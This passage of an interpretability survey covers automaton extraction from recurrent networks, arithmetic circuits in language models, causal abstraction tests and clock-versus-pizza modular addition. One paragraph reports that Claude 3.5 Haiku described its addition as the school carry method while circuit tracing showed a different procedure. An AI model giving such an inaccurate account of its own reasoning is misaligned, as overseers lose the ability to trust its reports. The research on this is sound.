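The problem in the doubling example also arises in other systems, but only those in which small differences grow. Suppose instead that a network's activity is near 0.1 after an even number of 1s and near 0.9 after an odd number, and that each update halves any deviation from these values. An activity of 0.14 is off by 0.04, and three symbols later it is off by only 0.005. An observer can put the boundary anywhere between the two groups of values and get the same two-state automaton, so the states come from the network and not from the observer's choice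 of boundary.

In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén regard it as well established that a recurrent network can reliably represent an automaton's states as regions of its state space. They add that such networks can also learn languages that no finite automaton can handle. Kolen's objection is therefore a reason to check whether a particular network has stable states, not a reason to reject every extracted automaton. Kolen accepted that the network's dynamics may not matter to an engineer who will keep only the automaton and discard the network.

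### Queries and counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues avoided fixing the cells in advance. They used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of question: whether a particular string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher also provides a string that the automaton gets wrong.

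A trained network can act as the teacher for questions about particular strings, since it only has to classify them. It can't say whether a whole automaton is correct. Weiss and colleagues therefore compare the automaton that L* proposes with another one, built from the network's internal states using very coarse cells. When the two automata disagree about a string, they run the network on it:

- If the L* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve its proposal.
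- If the cell-based automaton is wrong, one of its cells contains states that lead to different answers, so the program splits that cell.

The program splits a cell only after it finds a continuation for which the network's outputs differ. This partly answers Kolen's objection, because he used the same test to define a state.

The method worked well on networks that had learned simple rules. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated automata, it recovered the exact language that the researchers had trained the network on. Omlin and Giles's method often produced more than 60,000 states on such networks and did not finish within 1,000 seconds. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, later used a different method to obtain faithful automata for the Tomita languages, seven standard test cases such as "no three 0s in a row".

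Weiss and colleagues also tried networks that had learned to recognise balanced brackets, which no finite automaton can do when nesting is unlimited. Each proposed automaton handled nesting up to some depth, and each counterexample led to an automaton that handled one more level. The automata eventually reached a depth of 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training examples. With random strings instead of the cell-based comparison, the automata reached a depth of only 2 or 3.

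An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 separate test examples. The extraction program quickly found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @.

The test set missed these errors because it came from the same generator as the training set. Half the examples were valid addresses and half were valid addresses with a few characters altered, so short strings like "25.net" were probably rare in both sets. Random strings would not have been a much better test. At most about one in 44 million random seven-character strings is a valid address, so an automaton that rejects everything would seem almost perfect. One clustering method that Weiss and colleagues tried on this network returned such an automaton.

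Their own method didn't find a good automaton for the email network either. After about three minutes it proposed one with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training examples. They suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent. When the method finishes, its two automata agree with each other, but they may still disagree with the network.

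### Checking every input

A program can easily check whether two finite automata always agree by running them side by side and tracking which pair of states they are in. An automaton with 10 states and one with 20 can form at most 200 pairs, so if they ever disagree, they do so on some string of fewer than 200 symbols.

Marzouk and de la Higuera studied recurrent networks and automata that give each string a number, such as its probability. They proved that when the network uses ReLU units and exact arithmetic, no algorithm can always decide whether it and an automaton give every string the same number. Their proof uses Siegelmann and Sontag's construction to build, for any Turing machine, a network that matches a simple automaton unless the machine halts. An algorithm that could always compare the two would therefore also decide which Turing machines halt, which no algorithm can do.

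If we consider only strings up to some length, we can compare the answers one by one, but Marzouk and de la Higuera show that the time needed can grow exponentially. The problem is easier when the network's numbers form a probability distribution. Because the probabilities add up to 1, we can estimate the largest difference between network and automaton by listing strings until the rest are too unlikely to matter. But computing that difference is NP-hard even over a limited set of strings, and this result extends to LSTMs and to networks with finite precision. A network on real hardware is itself a finite automaton, but it usually has far too many states for the side-by-side check.

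In practice, researchers compare the rules with the network on a sample of inputs. If the two disagree on 0.3% of inputs, a test of 1,000 random inputs has about a 5% chance of finding no disagreement. Rarer disagreements are easy to miss, even when they follow a simple pattern.

Random tests can miss rare inputs on which a network fails. In the five-digit sum 77778 + 22222, the last digits produce a carry that passes through all the others. This happens only if the two numbers' last digits add up to at least 10 (45 of 100 pairs) and each of the other four pairs adds up to exactly 9 (10 of 100 pairs). The chance is 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or about one in 22,000, so a random test of 1,000 sums has only a 4% chance of including such a case. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small transformer, studied by Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez, that could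 add five-digit numbers but failed on these sums.

### Do language models follow rules for arithmetic?

Researchers have mostly looked for rules in the internal workings of large language models rather than fitting an automaton to the models' answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including Llama3-8B, solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B receives any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has no separate digits to line up and subtract.

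They identified a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for most of its performance. When they set every component outside the circuit to its average activity, the circuit preserved 96% of the full model's performance. However, they used only problems that the model answers correctly, so this figure, like TREPAN's fidelity, is a poor guide to the model's mistakes.

For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues then examined the 3,200 most important units in the later layers. Many responded to a simple pattern and raised the scores of matching answers. For example, one was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180. If another unit raises the scores of results that end in 8, the two together give 158, 168 and 178 the largest boost, and other units can raise one of these above the others. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the units to patterns of this type,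 and called the combination a "bag of heuristics".

To test this account, they switched off all the units for one pattern at a time. Average accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from about 95% to 66%, and it fell less on other problems. The model could often still answer correctly using the remaining units. The problems it got wrong had more matching units on average than those it got right, so the errors do not seem to come from a lack of applicable heuristics. On the problems it got wrong, the matching units gave slightly less support to the right answer.

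A bag of heuristics is still a set of rules, though a long one and very different from the method children learn. Nikankin and colleagues admit that they chose the pattern categories themselves and that this could bias the result. Kolen's objection also stems from the choice of categories, since different ones might have made the same units look more organised.

Researchers at Anthropic found a simpler combination of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024. They traced how it adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths:

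- One path estimates the size of the answer, and concludes that the sum is near 92.
- The other works out the last digit. It has, in effect, memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be almost 5 too high or too low without changing the answer, so an approximate method and a small table together give an exact result.

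When asked how it had found the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the school method, which presumably appears often in the model's training data, but the tracing showed no sign of it. A model's description of its own steps is therefore weak evidence of its procedure, as a person's can be.

The tracing also has a fidelity problem, because it follows the steps in a "replacement model" rather than in the original network. According to *Circuit Tracing*, this model replaces parts of the original with more interpretable components that only approximate them.

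### Adding on circles

Other researchers have described the heuristics as parts of a more orderly method. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a "Clock" algorithm. On a ten-hour clock, for instance, moving 9 hours forward from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of their sum, 15.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses several such circles at once, with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. A number's position on each circle is its remainder after division by the number of steps. For 36 + 59, four of the circles would work like this:

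| Steps in the circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The three smallest circles determine only the last digit. The largest could give the whole answer alone, but Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the same researchers, suggests that large circles are too imprecise to separate neighbouring numbers. If so, the large circles give the answer's rough size and the small ones give its last digit, much as the two paths do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

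Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 units in one layer, about 0.2% of the units there. These fall into separate groups, each working on a different circle. This revises the view that the model relies on a bag of unrelated heuristics, at least for addition. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 looks like an isolated rule on its own, but it works as part of a group. However, the result covers one operation in one model, whereas Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations and four models and had argued that circles were only part of the mechanism. Feucht and colleagues also had to make the signals ten times stronger than normal to change the model's answers by moving numbers around the circles. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete", and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models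 as an open problem.

The model also uses the same 28 units for questions that don't look like arithmetic. To find the month six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. This helps explain its wrong answers, which often came from computing the right sum and then failing to convert it to the right month. For "twenty months after October", for example, it could compute 30 but fail to convert it to June. A decision tree fitted to the model's answers might predict such an error but could not show which step had failed.

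Rules found in one setting don't always carry over to another. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the component that adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations, where the model works out a journal's year from its volume number. By contrast, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes a circuit that passes on the numbers in plain sums but failed on word problems and computer code.

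Longer sums are another kind of new input. A model that writes an answer from left to right has to account for a carry before it reaches the digits that produce it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that language models use a simple heuristic of looking only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on whether the ones produce a carry. They do, which makes the answer 402, but a model that looks no further than the tens can't determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

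With two numbers, this uncertainty arises only when the next digits add up to 9, which happens 10% of the time for random digits. With four numbers, the carry can be as high as 3, so the answer is uncertain whenever the sum of the next digits ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens 30% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues found that the heuristic works fairly well for two numbers and fails for more, so a high score on sums of two numbers would not have reliably predicted how well these models add longer lists.

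## When does a symbolic program count as the network's own algorithm?

Rules extracted from a network may match its answers on every input yet describe steps that the network never takes. For example, a program can add three numbers x, y and z by first adding x and y, y and z, or x and z. All three orders give the same sum, so comparing answers cannot show which of them, if any, a network follows.

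Finding the right information inside the network isn't enough either. A probe (a small model trained to read a value from a network's activations) might detect x + y in a unit that has no effect on the output. Griffiths and colleagues think progress here requires philosophical work as well as better tools, because researchers need to know when to conclude that one system implements another.

### Swapping a partial sum

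*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a causal test. A program is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match each of the program's variables with a separate group of the network's units, so that changing a group's activity has the effect the program predicts for changing the matching variable.

Their example is a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y at some location L, then adds z. They test this with an interchange intervention:

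1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It answers 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activity at L.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activity at L with the recorded activity.
4. Compare the answer with the program's prediction. The partial sum is now 4 + 5 = 9 and z is still 3, so the answer should be 12.

An answer of 12 would show that L affects the output, which a probe can't show. But this pair of inputs can't distinguish the three programs. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two of them adds 6. Copying from (4, 0, 9) is more informative:

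| What L holds | Answer after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Answer after copying from (4, 0, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 7 |
| y + z | 12 | 10 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

The definition therefore requires the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. For larger problems, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. The edits to tensor-product constituents in GPT-OSS were a similar test.

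Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words like "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. A symbolic program can solve the task by comparing the two sentences phrase by phrase and combining the results. BERT got 88.5% of a hard test set right, and swaps showed that it partly followed the program's structure. An LSTM got 46.3% right and showed no such structure.

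Even a perfect score doesn't show that the network carries out the program's step at the tested location. Suppose a network copies x, y and z into three units and then adds all three at once. If L is the pair of units for x and y, copying their activity from (4, 0, 9) into the run on (1, 2, 3) replaces 1 and 2 with 4 and 0, and the answer is 7, as predicted. The network passes this test for every pair of inputs, although it never computes x + y separately. It also passes the tests for y + z and x + z.

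Causal abstraction allows this because many states of the network may correspond to one state of the program. Here, (4, 0) and (1, 3) both count as a partial sum of 4. Strong equivalence, as Buller defines it, requires a one-to-one match, so it would rule this network out. One could add a similar requirement to the test, that inputs with the same partial sum leave L in the same state. But a trained network's activities usually vary a little for reasons that don't affect its answers, so someone would have to decide how much variation to ignore.

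### The stone that computes

Philosophers had already noticed that almost anything counts as a computer if the rules for matching its states to a program's are loose enough. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, such as a stone, implements every finite automaton. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B, while a stone in the sun warms from 10 to 11, 12 and 13 degrees. If we label the stone's state A at 10 and 12 degrees and B at 11 and 13, the stone goes through the same sequence. We could choose other labels to match any other automaton.

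Chalmers replied that implementation also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. An automaton has a rule for every combination of state and input, including those that never occur. The labels fit what the stone actually did, but they give no reason to think it would have followed the automaton's rules if it had started in another state or received another input.

Chalmers also thought that the parts of a state matter. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains that his version of an automaton has states made of several components. To implement it, a physical system must have a part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do.

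Causal abstraction makes this idea more precise. If we change the network, run it and translate the result into the program's terms, we must get the same outcome as if we translate the change first and then run the program with it. Interchange interventions also meet Chalmers's demand for evidence about states that did not occur, because combining a partial sum from one run with z from another can put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces.

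We still have to decide which translations to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe two circuits that take four binary digits and check whether the statements "the first two are the same" and "the last two are the same" are both true or both false. One circuit makes both comparisons and then compares the results. The other compares the first two digits but computes the answer directly from all four, without separately comparing the last two.

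The second circuit's state nevertheless determines the result of the missing comparison. If the first two digits are the same, the last two must also be the same when the final answer is "yes" and must differ when it is "no". We can therefore redescribe the second circuit as the first without losing any information, and every change to one has a counterpart in the other. But no part of the second circuit compares the last two digits.

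### Matching any network to any algorithm

In networks, information about one variable is often spread over many units that also carry other information, so swapping whole units can swap that other information too. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) includes a version of the test for this case, the distributed interchange intervention. Researchers transform a layer's activities into a new set of variables, swap some of these, then transform the result back. They usually train this transformation, called the alignment map, so that the network's answers after a swap match the program's. The map is normally linear, so each new variable is a weighted sum of activities.

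Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction of this kind, the test becomes trivial. If the map may be as complex as one likes, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- One could list all the possible inputs, as one could for finite texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activities in any layer.
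- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activity that leads to it.
- The network has enough units and layers to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since each pattern of activity comes from only one input, the map can recover the input from the pattern and assign whatever values the algorithm would have computed from it. After a swap, the map can produce a pattern that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The network will then pass every test, but only because the map contains the algorithm.

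These assumptions are fairly reasonable. Sutter and colleagues show that untrained transformers almost certainly satisfy the second one if they compute with exact numbers, though real networks round their numbers. The third can fail in theory, but language models with large vocabularies seem able to produce every word.

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used a small three-layer network on a version of the four-item comparison. Linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network made its comparisons. With more complex maps, this difference disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. A complex map reached over 80% accuracy even when the network's weights were random. For one algorithm, however, accuracy stayed around 50%, probably because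 the map was still not complex enough.

They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm first checks whether the person giving was mentioned first or second, then names the other person.

The two smallest models never learned the task, and the 410-million-parameter model began to learn it only after about 3,000 training steps. Yet complex maps perfectly matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size. An untrained model can't be using an algorithm for a task it can't do, so the maps must have supplied the algorithm. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes the network already gives the right answers.

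### Tens of thousands of explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem without using complex maps. They trained very small networks on logical functions and counted the explanations that met researchers' usual standards.

One network, with two middle layers of three units each, computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Even this simple function has several algorithms. One computes "a or b, but not both", and another computes "a without b, or b without a". When both inputs are 1, the intermediate results "a or b" and "both" are 1 in the first algorithm, while "a without b" and "b without a" are 0 in the second.

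Méloux and colleagues used two common strategies. In the first, researchers find a circuit that reproduces the network's answers by itself, then interpret its units. This produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. In the second, researchers propose an algorithm and look for units that respond to interchange interventions as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms this way and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

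The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Strategy | Median number of explanations, 2 units per middle layer | Median number, 5 units per middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | 38 | 910,000 |
| Propose an algorithm, then locate it | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match for the second strategy, and none had exactly one interpretation for the first.

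The larger totals are less alarming than they look. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, but someone who wants to know only which algorithm the network uses may not mind where it is. Their interpretations of circuits also had to fit the units' activities but didn't have to pass an intervention test. The 159 matches did, so they are better evidence of a problem.

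The task also provides very little evidence. Apart from some added noise, two binary inputs have only four combinations, so there are only 16 ordered pairs for swaps. A richer task should rule out more explanations, and the numbers did fall when a network had to compute up to four functions at once. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They didn't count algorithms in that network, so it is unclear how many different procedures would pass in a large one.

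### A clock and a pizza

Modular addition is a good test case because neural networks are known to solve it in more than one way. It works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Networks trained on this task often learn to assign each number two coordinates that place it on a circle.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found a network that adds angles, the "clock" procedure that Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for language models. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, one full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2. The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5. It finds the coordinates of the sum by multiplying:

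- cosine: 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
- sine: (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the coordinates of 2.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that other networks average the two positions instead. For 9 and 5, the average is (−0.43, −0.25), a point inside the circle in the direction of 7. The midpoints for 6 + 8 and 7 + 7 lie in the same direction, while those for 0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 3 + 11 lie in the direction of 1. All these pairs add up to 2 on the dial, so their midpoints all lie on the line through 1 and 7. Every other answer has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. The network finds the answer by identifying which slice contains the midpoint.

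The pizza algorithm has to treat both ends of a line alike, which it can do by taking absolute values. A layer of ReLU units can compute these easily, whereas the clock algorithm needs to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) makes the same contrast between adding angles and adding positions.

The pizza has a weakness. If two numbers are directly opposite each other, as 10 and 4 are, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. More generally, the further apart the two numbers are, the weaker the signal for the right answer:

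| Sum | Hours apart on the dial | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 + 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Real networks avoid this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so that numbers far apart on one circle are closer together on another. Both kinds of network can therefore reach 100% accuracy.

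Zhong and colleagues used other evidence to tell them apart. They trained two networks on a dial with 59 positions. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other had fixed attention, which cannot do the multiplication that the clock needs.

| Test | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Does the right answer's score depend on the distance between the inputs? | Strongly | Much less |
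| Do small changes to the two inputs affect a score in the same way? (1 means exactly the same) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The pizza algorithm predicts the results in the middle column. With a single circle, the network with fixed attention was right only 32.8% of the time and failed at particular distances, as the pizza also predicts. The pizza's formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's scores on a single circle, against about 75% for the clock's. The ordinary network fitted the clock better, but not perfectly, because its scores varied with the sum of the two numbers, which the clock doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect an imperfect last step causes this.

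As the strength of attention varied between these extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from one procedure to the other, and some seemed to use both. But only about a third of the one-layer transformers in these experiments, and about a tenth of the deeper ones, arranged their numbers in circles. Most of the networks that learned the task therefore used neither the clock nor the pizza in the form described here.

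### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. That algorithm resembles a method, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, for finding a number from its remainders. On a twelve-hour dial, 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is 2, 6 or 10. The answer must therefore be 2, the only number on both lists.

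This exact method won't work on a dial with 59 positions, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. Each unit responds to a group of answers that are close together on one circle. Answers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another, so a few circles are enough to single out the right answer.

The theory predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the dial. Clock, pizza and simpler feed-forward networks all followed this pattern. First-layer units in all three also responded in the same wave-like way once the numbers were reordered to fit each unit's circle. On a dial with 66 positions, where the exact method is available, the networks tended to use circles that match that method.

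McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard graph search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a linked list or a queue. The comparison seems fair for how networks combine circles, but it leaves out what happens on each circle, where the clock and the pizza differ. Someone who knew only the shared algorithm couldn't predict that, after losing most of their circles, one network would fail on opposite numbers and the other would not.

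So whether the two networks use the same algorithm depends on which operations count as single steps, as Pylyshyn said of programs in general. They can count as the same if "find the answers that fit this circle" is one step, but not if multiplying and taking absolute values are separate steps. McCracken and colleagues' description also fits transformers with several layers less closely. Units after the first layer often respond to the sum of the two inputs as well as to each input separately, so the simple wave pattern no longer describes them.

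### Limiting the mapping

The most direct remedy for Sutter and colleagues' problem is to allow only linear maps, and some evidence supports this. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps became more successful as the model got better at the task, whereas the most complex maps succeeded from the start. A map that works only when the network can do the task is more likely to describe something the network has learned.

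But a linear map will miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found such cases. Researchers who assume linear storage to run the test can't also use it to find out whether storage is linear. Tests with linear maps sometimes produced the predicted answer more often than the model alone produced the right one, so even a linear map may contribute part of the solution. The network that adds three numbers at once also passes the test without any transformation.

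Another option is to allow complex maps but prefer simple ones. It is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map, and researchers never settled the same question for probes. Méloux and colleagues raise a similar objection to preferring the smallest circuit, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one more unit.

### Testing on new cases

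A map that contains the algorithm as memorised cases should fail on new ones. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and applied it to sentences with another. Its accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard also think that generalisation and prediction are the best guides to which maps to accept.

However, the new cases have to differ from the training examples in the right way. Sutter and colleagues' maps for untrained networks did well on new examples with familiar names, and the problem appeared only when the names were new. A failure on new names is also ambiguous, because the map may have learned too little about them even if the network handles them by the same procedure as the old ones. Trying the same kind of map on an untrained network is a useful check, since success there shows that the map can perform the task by itself.

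Predicting errors is a harder test to pass by accident. The pizza algorithm predicts which sums a network will get wrong when only one circle is left, and it does so without a trained map. Pylyshyn wanted the same kind of evidence from people's mistakes. Zhong and colleagues had to remove circles first because the intact network made no mistakes to predict. The damaged network may no longer be the one we wanted to explain. This seems a minor worry for modular addition, where the intact network's scores show the same dependence on distance, but it could be serious for a network whose remaining parts change what they do when one is removed.

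Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to cover the whole network. Researchers would then have to show that the units they leave out make no difference, as well as that the chosen units are sufficient. This would rule out many partial circuits, but checking every combination of units is impractical in a large network.

### Doing without a single answer

Perhaps a network doesn't need to have a single correct explanation. Physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider taking a similar view of networks, accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control what the network does.

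This works as long as the explanations match on everything anyone wants to predict. The two formulations of mechanics do, but the clock and pizza algorithms imply different results when a network loses some of its circles. If two explanations have passed every test so far but predict different results for some further intervention, researchers can carry out that intervention and reject at least one. If no possible intervention would distinguish them, it is hard to say what would make one of them the network's own algorithm.

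*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method for estimating whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is, so the method does not require choosing an algorithm. The paper tests it on small networks and pretrained language models. Such a comparison could show that an explanation of one network is likely to apply to another, but someone would still have to find and test the explanation in at least one of them.
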